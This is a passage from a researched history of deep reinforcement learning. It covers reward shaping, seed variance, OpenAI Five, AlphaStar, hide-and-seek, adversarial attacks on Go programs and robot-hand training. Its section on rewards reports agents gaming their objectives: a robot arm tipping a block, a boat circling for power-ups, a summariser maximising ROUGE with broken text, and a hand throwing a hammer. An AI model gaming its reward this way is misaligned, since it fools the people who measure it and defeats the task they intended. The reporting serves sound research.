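Self-play avoids most of this difficulty, because the result of an evenly matched game provides close to one bit of information, and AlphaZero's search adds a target for every move. A robot learning to open a door has no evenly matched opponent, and at first it only fails. The one-bit limit also applies to language models. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that a model may write hundreds of thousands of tokens (pieces of text) before it receives a single reward, which often indicates only success or failure. However, such a model does not start from random choices, so it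 is much more likely to succeed.

### Rewards along the way

Because feedback after each choice cuts the number of tries from 10²⁰ to 200, the obvious remedy is to reward progress as well as success, which researchers call reward shaping. But someone has to define progress in a formula, and RL can reinforce behavior that scores well on the formula without doing what its designer meant.

Irpan collected examples of systems that scored well without doing the intended task. A robot arm had to stack a red block on a blue one, and its reward for lifting depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to tip the block over, which raises that face without lifting the block. In a boat-racing game, the agent earned more points by circling to collect power-ups than by finishing the race. Salesforce trained a text summariser to maximise ROUGE, an automatic measure of how closely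 a summary matches one written by a person. The summariser got the best ROUGE score but wrote broken fragments, and the company chose a different model.

Irpan also repeated stories he had heard from colleagues. In one, a simulated hand that was supposed to hammer in a nail punched it in instead. After the researchers added a reward for picking up the hammer, the hand picked it up and threw it at the nail.

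Atari avoids this problem because the score is the goal, so the success of MuZero and EfficientZero there is not evidence about it either way. The more relevant approach in 2018 was to learn the reward from people. Irpan cited work from 2017 in which a network learned to predict human ratings of an agent's behaviour, and the predicted ratings were easier to learn from than the original hand-written reward. This method replaces a formula with human judgement, but requires collecting ratings.

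### Local optima

A correct reward can still lead an agent into a local optimum, a poor behaviour that is still better than any similar one. Irpan's favourite case came from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that can only move forwards or backwards and earns reward for speed. One agent learned to move on its back with its legs in the air.

He guessed that the robot at first moved at random and learned to fall forwards because that earned more than standing still. It would then have found that a strong push turned the fall into a flip, which earned slightly more. Once it landed on its back every time, wriggling forwards would have been easier to discover than getting up and learning to run. Each step would have increased its reward. But an RL agent collects its own training data, so the more firmly it settles into one behaviour, the less it sees of any other.

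Score charts can hide such failures. Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a simulated swimmer that could earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing. Its learning curve rose as if it were learning to swim, and the failure was visible only in the video.

The standard remedy is to reward the agent for exploring. Irpan knew of several such methods, some from the 1980s, but of none that worked consistently in all environments. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) came closest to such a method for Atari. Its agent receives a bonus for reaching situations that are new in the current episode, and a larger one if they have also been rare throughout training. It learns 32 policies, which range from very exploratory to purely score-seeking and differ in how much weight they give to distant rewards. Before each episode, a controller picks a policy based on each one's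 recent scores.

Agent57 was the first deep RL agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*. MuZero had a higher median score but beat the benchmark on only 51 games, and it played *Venture* no better than at random. Agent57 needed 5 billion frames to pass the benchmark on 51 games and 78 billion, over 40 years of play, to pass it on *Skiing*. *Skiing* gives its reward only at the end, with a five-second penalty for each missed gate, so the agent has to work out which of its many earlier actions lost it time. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) reduced the 78 billion frames to 390 million, or about 75 days of play. They also pointed out that a frame limit as low as EfficientZero's encourages researchers to concentrate on games where exploration is easy.

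A novelty bonus can also mislead. Agent57's predecessor played *Surround*, a game about trapping an opponent's snake, no better than a random player. Trapping the snake earned a point but sent the agent back to the start, while wandering kept showing it something new. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues fixed this by using separate networks to estimate the rewards from points and from novelty. The bonus also depends on progress being visible. In the 20-choice task, it would help if every right choice opened a new screen, but not if all the screens looked alike until the end.

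### Runs that fail by chance

Whether an agent gets stuck can depend on the random seed, a number that determines the initial weights and every random choice during training. Irpan ran the same program ten times, changing only the seed, on one of the simplest control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and holding it upright. Three runs failed. He explained that a policy that happens to find good examples early goes on to collect more, while an unlucky one increasingly predicts that nothing will work.

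*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) measured how much this distorts research by testing four widely used algorithms on simulated robots. In the best-known experiment, one of the robots, HalfCheetah, was trained ten times using TRPO with identical settings except for the random seed, and the runs were divided into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed with p = 0.0016, far beyond the usual threshold for statistical significance. If one group had been labelled "old method" and the other "new method", a researcher could have published the difference as progress. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that every deep RL paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

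Details that papers often left out mattered just as much:

- **Network size.** On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the algorithm PPO scored 2,790 with two layers of 64 units in its policy network and 61 with layers of 400 and 300.
- **Code.** Three published versions of TRPO scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah with the same settings.
- **Choice of task.** The algorithm DDPG was the best of the four on HalfCheetah and the worst on Hopper.

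Unreliable training also makes every experiment take more computation and time. A researcher has to repeat a million-step run with several seeds for each setting tried. Irpan expected to need two or three weeks to reproduce one published algorithm and took six, because a failed run might mean a bug, a bad setting or bad luck. Andrej Karpathy had written while at OpenAI that even well-tuned RL produced a bad policy 30% of the time.

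Chen Tessler's *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works*, a reply published two years after Irpan's post, declared this problem largely solved. Tessler, of the Technion in Israel, wrote that newer algorithms and massive parallel computing let agents find good solutions consistently. His own examples partly undercut this claim, because they depended on tuning. The algorithm TD3 failed completely on a simulated humanoid until he adjusted its settings, and then it competed with the best algorithms. A setting that was ideal for the Hopper task was also wrong for the swimmer task. So training became reliable for people who had the resources to tune it for each task.

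Statistics also remained a weak point. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found in 2021 that comparing averages of five runs on EfficientZero's benchmark gave a false positive more than half the time, and that some well-known improvements disappeared under proper analysis. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) still warns that "a single lucky seed is not evidence". EfficientZero's own scores come from only three runs, but its mean was more than two and a half times the previous best, a gap that is hard to attribute to luck.

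### Skill in one environment only

An agent that trains successfully may learn very little that applies outside its training environment. Irpan described an experiment in which pairs of agents learned to play laser tag against each other. The researchers repeated the training with five random seeds, then matched player 1 from one run with player 2 from another. Agents that had skilfully chased and shot their training partners played badly against the new opponents, although the game was the same. In a simpler game that Irpan had studied himself, an agent trained against a perfect opponent did worse against an imperfect one because it had never seen an opponent make mistakes.

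Self-play in symmetrical games seemed to suffer less from this, and Irpan suspected that was because both sides improve at the same speed. He also expected training on a wide variety of environments to help in principle, but as of early 2018 he did not think deep RL could handle a diverse set of tasks.

This objection still applied to MuZero, Agent57 and EfficientZero. Each algorithm works on many games but trains a new network for every game. Even after 40 years of game time on *Skiing*, Agent57 starts *Pong* from random weights. The Atari scores don't measure transfer either, because the agent plays the game it trained on. Other researchers tested agents on levels and games that were new to the agents.

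In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about what EfficientZero meant. Yudkowsky saw a sudden jump in what he considered the line of research closest to AGI. Christiano replied that few people had worked on that benchmark, so a fourfold gain in a year was not very surprising. He also said that learning an Atari game from scratch in two hours is mostly a matter of learning to see, and is "totally unrelated" to how people learn such games quickly. This is a good objection, because people already know how to see when they start a new game. Christiano was more interested in learning all 57 games jointly.

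The Gradient's *How to fix reinforcement learning* quotes Hassabis making a similar point about board games. He called transfer learning "the key to actually general intelligence" and said he had played so many games that he never started a new one from scratch, while machines could not yet use past experience in this way.

### What people already know

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much this earlier knowledge helps players. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then changed its appearance to hide one kind of clue at a time, but kept the layout, reward and shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each version without instructions.

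| Version | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Ladders look normal but need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| Plain coloured blocks replace objects and ladders | 4.3 minutes |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Objects have misleading looks, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes |
| As with the disguised empty space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes |
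| Plain blocks sit among many identical decoys | 7.7 minutes |
| All of these visual clues hidden | 20 minutes |

In the last version, players died 40 times on average instead of about three, and their movements looked almost random. So many gave up that the researchers had to more than double the pay, and the 20-minute figure may therefore understate the difficulty. The most valuable knowledge was also the most general: things that stand out are worth investigating, and things that look alike behave alike.

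This game was too large for the RL agents of the time, so Dubey and colleagues tested one on a smaller game. People finished that in about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 when new graphics made the objects unrecognisable. The agent, which had a curiosity bonus, needed about 4 million. The new graphics didn't change that figure, because the agent had never recognised the objects. It slowed by nearly half when similar things no longer looked alike, which the researchers attribute to an assumption of visual similarity built into its type of network.

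The study shows that prior knowledge accounts for much of people's speed, but not all of it. Hiding the visual clues made people 11 times slower, while the agent needed over 1,000 times as many actions as people on the smaller game. People playing the 20-minute version still knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves a character left and that games have goals, which may explain some of the remaining gap. Reversing the direction keys, for example, raised the time in the original game to about three minutes. People may also learn more from each attempt, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

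Priors can also do harm. In another small game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. An agent moving at random found hidden rewards and collected almost four times as much as they did. DeepMind had left human games out of AlphaGo Zero's training partly for this reason.

Andrey Kurenkov, a graduate student at Stanford, thought this reason had been given too much weight. In The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* (2018), he compared pure RL to learning a board game from a friend who explains the legal moves but not how to win. He argued that an agent could start with human knowledge and still surpass it, because further training can correct any errors in that knowledge. AlphaGo Zero's victory over AlphaGo Master, which had started from human games, is some evidence against him. But an agent can easily play millions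 of practice games of Go, so a head start matters less there than in almost any other task.

### When deep RL did work

Irpan looked for deep RL in practical use and found two good examples, both at Google: cutting power consumption in data centres and designing image-recognition networks automatically. From these and the successes in games he drew up a list of conditions that make learning easier. None is strictly necessary, and each one helps:

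- The agent can generate almost unlimited experience.
- Developers can begin with a simplified version of the problem. OpenAI's 2017 Dota program played only the early part of a one-against-one game, with a single character and purchases fixed in advance.
- The agent can learn by self-play, controlling both sides of a competitive game.
- There is a clean reward that the agent can learn from and cannot exploit, such as a win or a loss.
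- If developers have to shape the reward, it arrives often and soon after the action that earned it.

Board games meet nearly all of these conditions, while a household robot meets very few. The automatic design of neural networks shows that a system with a good reward can succeed even when each attempt takes a lot of computation. The system had to train a whole network to test each design, yet it found an excellent one after only 12,800 attempts. Its reward was the network's accuracy, which reflects even a one-point improvement and is also what the designers wanted.

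Irpan listed several ways the field might escape these limits, including faster hardware, learned models and better transfer between tasks. Another was to use reinforcement learning (RL) "just as the fine-tuning step". A faster method, such as imitating people, would first give the agent a reasonable policy, which RL would then improve. In the 20-choice task, an agent that picked the right option half the time at each step would succeed about once in a million tries instead of once in 10²⁰.

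The original AlphaGo had worked this way, and DeepMind had dropped the imitation step only four months before Irpan wrote. He thought a prior that would let an agent quickly pick up new everyday tasks in the real world would be very hard to design by hand. His main hope was meta-learning, in which an agent trains on many related tasks so that it learns the next one faster. He did not mention pretraining on large amounts of text.

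## Self-play in Dota 2 and StarCraft II, 2017 to 2019

Between 2017 and 2019, OpenAI and DeepMind applied self-play to two video games, Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Both lack two features that make Go easier: Go players see the whole board, and they have at most 362 choices per turn. In the video games, players see only what is near their own units, act in real time and make thousands of decisions per game. OpenAI (2018) hoped that systems able to solve such games would be "highly general" and useful outside them.

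### The one-against-one bot

Each Dota 2 player controls a character called a hero, who earns gold, buys items and fights alongside creeps, weak soldiers that the computer sends out for each side. A team wins by destroying the Ancient, a building in the enemy base. OpenAI started with a bot that played games with one hero per side. According to OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), the bot learned from scratch by self-play, without imitating people or using tree search.

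OpenAI's Dota 2 bot improved quickly. In early June 2017 it beat a tester rated above only about 15% of players. On 8 July it narrowly beat a semi-professional for the first time. By 11 August it had beaten several of the world's best players, including the former champion Dendi on stage at The International, the game's main annual tournament.

OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes the bot's training method as self-play with small amounts of "coaching". Four days before the stage match, the professional player Pajkatt won a game by buying a magic wand, a healing item, unusually early. The bot had trained only with sets of purchases from a list OpenAI had drawn up, and it had never faced an early wand. The team added the purchase to the list and kept training the bot.

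OpenAI then let visitors to the tournament try to beat the bot by any means, and they played over 1,000 games. Some won by walking past the bot's towers and getting dozens of its creeps to chase them around the map until the bot lost its tower. Others bought items that made them faster than the bot at the start. A top professional had called the bot unbeatable that same week. OpenAI thought it could counter each trick by adding it to training, but expected the five-against-five game to need a system that could handle situations it had never seen.

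### How OpenAI Five learned

A full game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five, the five-player program, made a decision every fourth frame, or about 20,000 per game. Berner, Brockman and colleagues report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that it chose among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions at each decision, depending on the hero. It received about 16,000 numbers describing the visible part of the game instead of screen images, because drawing the screen in every training game would have taken too much computation. Five copies of one network, with 159 million weights and a memory of earlier observations, controlled the five heroes.

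OpenAI had planned to begin by training its Dota 2 agent to imitate people, and had downloaded 5.8 million expert games to do so, but it started from random weights instead. Human games influenced only the random changes that the team made to heroes' purchases during training.

The learning algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an existing model-free method. The network outputs a probability for each action and a forecast of future reward. After a stretch of play, the program compares the forecast with the result. If the forecast was 2.0 and the result was worth 2.5, the difference of +0.5 is called the advantage, and training makes the chosen action more likely in similar situations. A negative advantage makes it less likely. PPO also limits how far one batch of games can change the policy. Once an action has become 20% more likely than it was during the game, raising its probability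 further does not improve the training objective.

This signal is much noisier than the search targets that AlphaZero had for every move, so OpenAI averaged it over up to three million time steps per update. Researchers, including OpenAI's own, had expected such long games to require new algorithms that plan in larger units than single actions. OpenAI (2019) reported with surprise that existing algorithms had instead needed more scale.

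The length of the game matters because RL usually discounts later rewards. A reward that arrives t steps in the future counts for only γᵗ of its value, where γ is slightly below 1. Berner and colleagues measured how far ahead the agent looks by the horizon

H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the time per step, 0.133 seconds. A γ of 0.9993 gives a horizon of about three minutes. Over the course of training, the team extended the horizon from one minute to 14. In a separate test, agents that continued training with horizons of 6 to 12 minutes beat the agent they had started from, which had trained with three.

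OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against older ones. The games against older versions were meant to keep it from forgetting how to beat strategies it no longer used.

### Rewards written by people

A win after 20,000 decisions is a very sparse reward, so the developers also rewarded progress. Each hero received 5 for a win, 6 for destroying an enemy barracks, 0.006 for each unit of gold and −1 for dying. The program subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward so that both sides could not gain from the same event.

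Another adjustment determined how far heroes shared their rewards. If a hero earned ρᵢ and the team's average was ρ̄, the hero received

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

where τ is a number that OpenAI called team spirit. Suppose one hero earns 10 and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 2. With τ at 0.3, the first hero receives 7.6 and each of the others 0.6. With τ at 1, all five receive 2. Training started with a low value, which made it clearer whose action had earned a reward, and ended at 1.

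Berner and colleagues also trained a smaller version on wins and losses alone. It learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, but needed far more experience. That program could beat beginners but not amateurs, so the experiment does not show whether OpenAI Five could have reached the professional level without the extra rewards.

The rewards also differed slightly from the goal of winning. While tracing a bug, one team member set 128 of the network's weights to zero, and the altered program won about 55% of its games against the original. Training probably hadn't produced this improvement because the change had almost no effect on the hand-written reward.

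The agents also needed help with exploration. Roshan is a powerful monster that a strong team gains a lot by killing. It defeated the early agents, which learned to stay away and would have kept avoiding it even once they were strong enough to win. The developers therefore randomized Roshan's health in each training game, so that it was sometimes easy to kill.

By the time it played the world champions, OpenAI Five had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing, or roughly 7 × 10²² operations. This counts only the updates to the network, which made up about 30% of the cost. Over ten months it played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota. Training took this much partly because the team changed the network or the game more than 20 times along the way. A second agent, trained from scratch with the final design, needed two months and a fifth of the computing, and won over 98% of its games against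 the original.

Gathering experience still took a great deal of computation. In a smaller experiment, reusing each piece of experience two or three times instead of collecting new games could halve the speed of learning.

### World champions and the public

The table shows OpenAI Five's main matches, in the order Berner and colleagues give them.

| Date | Opponent | Games won–lost |
|---|---|---|
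| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | Two top teams at The International | 0–2 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2–0 |

OpenAI lost the third game on 5 August after the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for its program. At The International, where a third party chose the heroes, the program kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game, according to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018). OpenAI attributed the later improvement mainly to eight times more training.

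OpenAI Five beat OG in a reduced version of Dota 2. Players could choose from 17 heroes instead of 117, and the game left out items that let a player control several units at once. OpenAI Five used hand-written rules to buy items, choose which abilities to improve and control the courier that delivers purchases.

The small pool also made it easier to choose a team. There are about 4.9 million ways to draw two teams of five from 17 heroes, so OpenAI could calculate the chance of winning in each match-up. Irpan (2019), in *OpenAI Finals*, pointed out that the full pool would rule out this calculation. With 117 heroes, there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ match-ups.

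OpenAI did try a larger pool of up to 25 heroes. After several weeks of training, the program's play with the new heroes had reached about the 95th percentile of human players, but it was improving too slowly to be ready for OG. In a small test of early training, however, a pool of 80 heroes slowed learning by only about 20%. More time might therefore have been enough, but OpenAI retired the program from competition without testing this.

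Noam Brown, who had built a superhuman poker program, told MIT Technology Review in 2018 that people might find weaknesses in OpenAI Five's style given enough time (*A team of AI algorithms just crushed expert humans*). From 18 to 21 April 2019, anyone could play against OpenAI Five online, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some before play had begun. Excluding all 3,140 abandoned games, its win rate was 99.0%.

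Only 29 teams beat OpenAI Five, winning 42 games between them. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reported that one team won ten of those games. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* explains how that team won ten in a row. Its players avoided the large group fights that OpenAI Five excelled at and attacked elsewhere on the map. They killed the program's creeps before the creeps could reach the team's base, because buildings are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby. They also used invisibility to attack buildings and escape, then bought items for destroying buildings and finished off the Ancient, which OpenAI Five was slow to defend.

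Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said in GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that hand-written game programs have. The evidence mostly supports him, since the first human victory came after 459 games and the winners were on average very highly rated. But ten wins in a row with one plan cannot be luck against a program that beat almost everyone else. The world champions had played only two games, too few to search for such a plan.

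### AlphaStar and its human teachers

StarCraft II is usually played by two players, who gather resources, build bases and command armies that can reach hundreds of units. Each plays one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. DeepMind's program AlphaStar chose among roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* why random exploration was unlikely to succeed. If an agent that has learned to fight with ground units tries building aircraft, it will at first use them badly and lose more often, so training will discourage it from building them. To discover that aircraft are useful, it would have to stumble on a precise sequence of thousands of steps.

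DeepMind therefore trained AlphaStar to imitate people before any reinforcement learning, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. With imitation alone, AlphaStar ranked above 84% of human players.

Human games continued to influence the reinforcement learning that followed. AlphaStar received a penalty whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network. In part of its training, it also earned rewards for following a build order from a human game, which is the sequence in which the player constructed buildings and units.

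Vinyals and colleagues measured what each use of human data contributed. They rated the resulting programs on an Elo scale where a program that never acts scores 0 and the game's easiest built-in opponent scores 418.

| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| RL with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| RL starting from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
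| The same, with human build orders as well | 1,540 |

Without human data, the program was worse than the game's easiest opponent. The experiment used one map, one pairing of races and limited training, so a longer run from scratch might have done better. Human games also helped during RL, which added 464 points to imitation when the penalty kept the agent close to human play, but only 84 when the agent was free to move away from it.

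Like the first AlphaGo, AlphaStar began with human games, so it was not an example of learning from scratch. OpenAI Five did not use imitation, but its developers wrote much of what a player needs to know into its rewards and purchasing rules, which gave it guidance similar to what AlphaStar got from replays.

### A league of opponents

StarCraft II also exposes a weakness of plain self-play. Strategy A may beat B and B may beat C, while C beats A. An agent that trains only against its latest self can cycle through such strategies indefinitely, forgetting how to beat earlier ones as it learns to beat the next. In DeepMind's tests, an agent trained by plain self-play earned almost as high a rating as one trained against a mixture of current and past opponents, but it did worse against its own earlier versions.

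DeepMind's solution was a league. It regularly saved frozen copies of its agents and kept them as opponents. The main agents, one for each race, spent about a third of their games on self-play and most of the rest on frozen players, chosen with a probability proportional to

(1 − x)ᵖ

where x is the agent's chance of beating that opponent and p is a positive constant. If p is 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time has a weight of 0.25, and one that it beats 90% of the time has a weight of 0.01. The agent meets the harder opponent 25 times as often.

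The league also contained agents trained only to find weaknesses. Main exploiters trained against the current main agents, and league exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. DeepMind periodically reset both kinds to the imitation network so that they would look for new weaknesses. An exploiter could lose to most opponents and still reveal a flaw for the main agent to correct. Adding exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824 in the simplified tests.

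Training took 44 days, used 32 of Google's TPU chips for each of the 12 agents, and created almost 900 players. Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million cycles of three players that included an exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. Cycles were therefore extremely common in the game, and the main agents had learned to avoid most of them.

AlphaStar then played people anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service. It reached ratings of 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. These placed it above 99.8% of ranked players and in Grandmaster, the top league. Dario Wünsch, a professional player who worked with the team, was rated about 6,336. AlphaStar was thus close to professional strength but not clearly better than the best humans.

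DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) stressed that its agent played the full game of StarCraft II. The agent had to move a camera to see parts of the map in detail, and DeepMind capped its rate of actions. An earlier version had beaten the professionals Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz 10–0 in December 2018, but it didn't have to use a camera and had looser limits on its actions. A prototype that did have to use a camera then lost to Komincz.

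AlphaStar earned its Battle.net ratings against opponents who did not know they were playing AlphaStar and could not practise against it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged that this test did not directly measure whether people could exploit the program by playing it repeatedly, which is how the most successful team had beaten OpenAI Five.

### Hide-and-seek

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment came closer to Sutskever's idea that a simple competitive game could teach more widely useful skills. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues described it in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). Two teams of simulated agents moved around a space with walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders earned +1 at each moment when no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. The agents received no reward for touching the objects.

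The seekers first learned to chase. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, and the seekers then learned to climb over the walls using ramps. The hiders responded by locking the ramps in place before the seekers could move. Much later, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, which worked because the simulator let an agent move itself even when it wasn't standing on the floor. Finally, after hundreds of millions of games, the hiders learned to lock every box before building their shelter.

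The sequence is good evidence that competition can produce a curriculum that nobody designed. Baker and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned anything reusable by training them further on five new tasks in the same simulated world. They compared these agents with agents that started from random weights and agents that had trained with a curiosity bonus.

The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than the curious agents on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking several boxes in the right order, and moving boxes to marked places. They did slightly worse at keeping count of objects and were a little slower to learn to build a shelter around an object, although hiders had spent much of their training building shelters. The researchers suspected that the agents' skills were too entangled to be reused separately.

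### Why the skill stayed in the game

Sutskever had argued that self-play creates an endless pressure to become more intelligent. These projects confirm that the pressure can produce complex behaviour, but it favours only abilities that help win the particular game. An agent that could add would gain nothing in hide-and-seek, however strong its opponents became. New strategies stopped appearing once the boxes and ramps offered no further advantage. For self-play to reward language or science, people would have to build a simulation with problems that require them.

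The networks' inputs and outputs were also specific to their games. OpenAI Five took in lists of Dota units and produced Dota commands, so it could not receive a chess position or an instruction in English. Researchers could have attached new inputs and outputs and trained it further, but the results from hide-and-seek suggest that the benefit might have been small even in a similar environment.

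OpenAI Five transferred some of its skill within Dota. It had trained only with copies of itself as teammates, yet it could play alongside people without further training, which surprised its developers. It also adapted to game updates when training continued. Berner and colleagues expected their training method to work in any zero-sum game between two teams if hundreds of thousands of copies of the game could run in parallel, but each new game would still need its own long training run. Other researchers tested directly whether agents could play games they had not trained on.

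### Blind spots

An agent in self-play learns only from situations that it and its opponents create. If no copy tries a strategy, the network gets no feedback on how to answer it. A misjudgement that both players share may also go uncorrected, because neither punishes the other. The Dota agents' trouble with the magic wand and invisible attackers probably came from gaps of this kind. In principle, a two-player zero-sum game has a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Self-play may come close to that strategy in common positions but remain far from it in rare ones.

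Self-play also left blind spots in Go, where it had been most successful. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, a self-trained Go program. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into serious blunders, although the attacker did not play Go well itself. The same attack worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

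KataGo remained vulnerable after its developers trained it on games against such attacks. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, including repeated rounds of training against new attackers and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Most of these attackers still used the same basic trick of surrounding a large ring of the program's stones that it wrongly treats as safe.

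## Robot hands, arms and legs, 2017 to 2022

OpenAI trained a robot hand with the same software and algorithm (PPO) that it used for OpenAI Five, and did not need to change either. But robotics lacks several advantages that games have. A physical robot moves in real time, so it cannot fit years of practice into a day. Robots also break, and when one drops an object, a person or a machine has to put it back before the next attempt. Training also requires measuring how well the robot did. A simulator provides the exact position of every object, but a physical robot needs sensors accurate enough to measure those positions, as Irpan pointed out.

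Training in a simulator avoids these problems, but a physics simulator, unlike a simulator for Go, only approximates friction, soft fingertips and stretching tendons. A policy can come to depend on details of the simulation that do not match the physical robot. OpenAI and a group at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, worked on making policies trained in simulation transfer to physical robots, while Google had physical robots practise for months.

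### Turning a block

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. They reasoned that with enough variety in training, the network might handle real images as one more variation. On real camera images, the network located objects to within about 1.5 cm, and a robot used its estimates to pick objects out of clutter.

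Domain randomization can vary the physics as well as the pictures, as OpenAI had done with its puck-pushing arm. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, applied it to the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a commercial robot hand with five fingers that motors move by pulling tendons. The hand had to turn a block on its palm to a target orientation, then to another, until it dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or completed 50. About 12 times a second, the policy chose how far to move each joint. The reward for each step was

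r = d(before) − d(after)

where d is the angle between the block's orientation and the target. Reaching the target earned 5 more, and dropping the block cost 20.

At the start of every simulated episode, the program chose new physical properties at random. Masses ranged from 50% to 150% of their normal values, friction from 70% to 130%, and the block's dimensions from 95% to 105%. The program also delayed actions, added noise to measurements and pushed the block with small random forces. As with the puck, the policy had to infer these values, using a memory of the episode so far. After the policy had handled the block for five seconds, the researchers could predict from that memory, with 80% accuracy, whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

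Learning the task took about three years of simulated experience without randomization and about 100 years with it. OpenAI's computers simulated those 100 years in 50 hours. The table shows how well different policies did on the physical hand, with ten trials each.

| Training | Median targets reached in a row |
|---|---|
| Everything randomized | 13 |
| No noise in the measurements | 8.5 |
| Everything randomized, policy without memory | 3.5 |
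| Fixed physical properties | 2 |
| No action delays, random forces or similar effects | 2 |
| No randomization | 0 |

The same policy reached a median of 13 rotations on the physical hand and 50, the maximum, in simulation. Its ten physical trials ranged from 1 to 50. Sometimes an edge of the object caught in a screw hole that the simulated hand did not have. With the wrist joint locked, a similar policy reached a median of 28.5. After further training on an eight-sided prism, the hand reached a median of 5, and with a sphere it never got beyond a few rotations. Andrychowicz and colleagues suspected that they had not randomized the properties that govern rolling. Domain randomization covers only the differences that people choose to vary, and a new object can introduce others.

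### The Rubik's cube

OpenAI's robot hand solved a Rubik's cube in October 2019, later than any of the dates the company's leaders had set. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used a conventional program, the Kociemba solver, to work out the sequence of moves, and a neural network to carry them out with the fingers of one hand. The network learned two actions, flipping the cube to bring another face to the top and turning the top face by 90 degrees.

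For the block, the team had spent months adjusting the randomization by hand. For the cube, it used automatic domain randomization, which widens the ranges as the policy improves:

1. Training begins in a single simulated environment, based on measurements of the physical robot.
2. The program picks one property, such as friction, and sets it to the top or bottom of its current range. It draws the other properties at random from theirs.
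3. It runs the policy in this environment and counts the successes.
4. Once it has enough results for that end of the range, it averages them. If the average is above an upper threshold, it extends the range by a fixed step, and if the average is below a lower threshold, it shrinks the range.

Akkaya and colleagues measured the variety of the resulting environments by

H = (1/d) Σ ln(highᵢ − lowᵢ)

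where d is the number of properties and each has a range from low to high. Doubling every range raises H by about 0.69. The hand-set ranges scored at most −0.57, and the best cube policy's ranges scored 0.48, so they were nearly three times as wide on average. Gravity, for example, varied between 6 and 14 m/s², compared with 9.8 on Earth.

The policy trained for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines, and gathered about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The researchers then tested it on one fixed scramble that takes 17 flips and 26 quarter turns, the most quarter turns that any cube can require. They started from a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which is as hard as solving it and easier to set up. Each policy had ten attempts.

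| Training | Sensing of the cube's faces | Average actions completed | Completed at least half | Completed all 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors inside the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Automatic ranges, months | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

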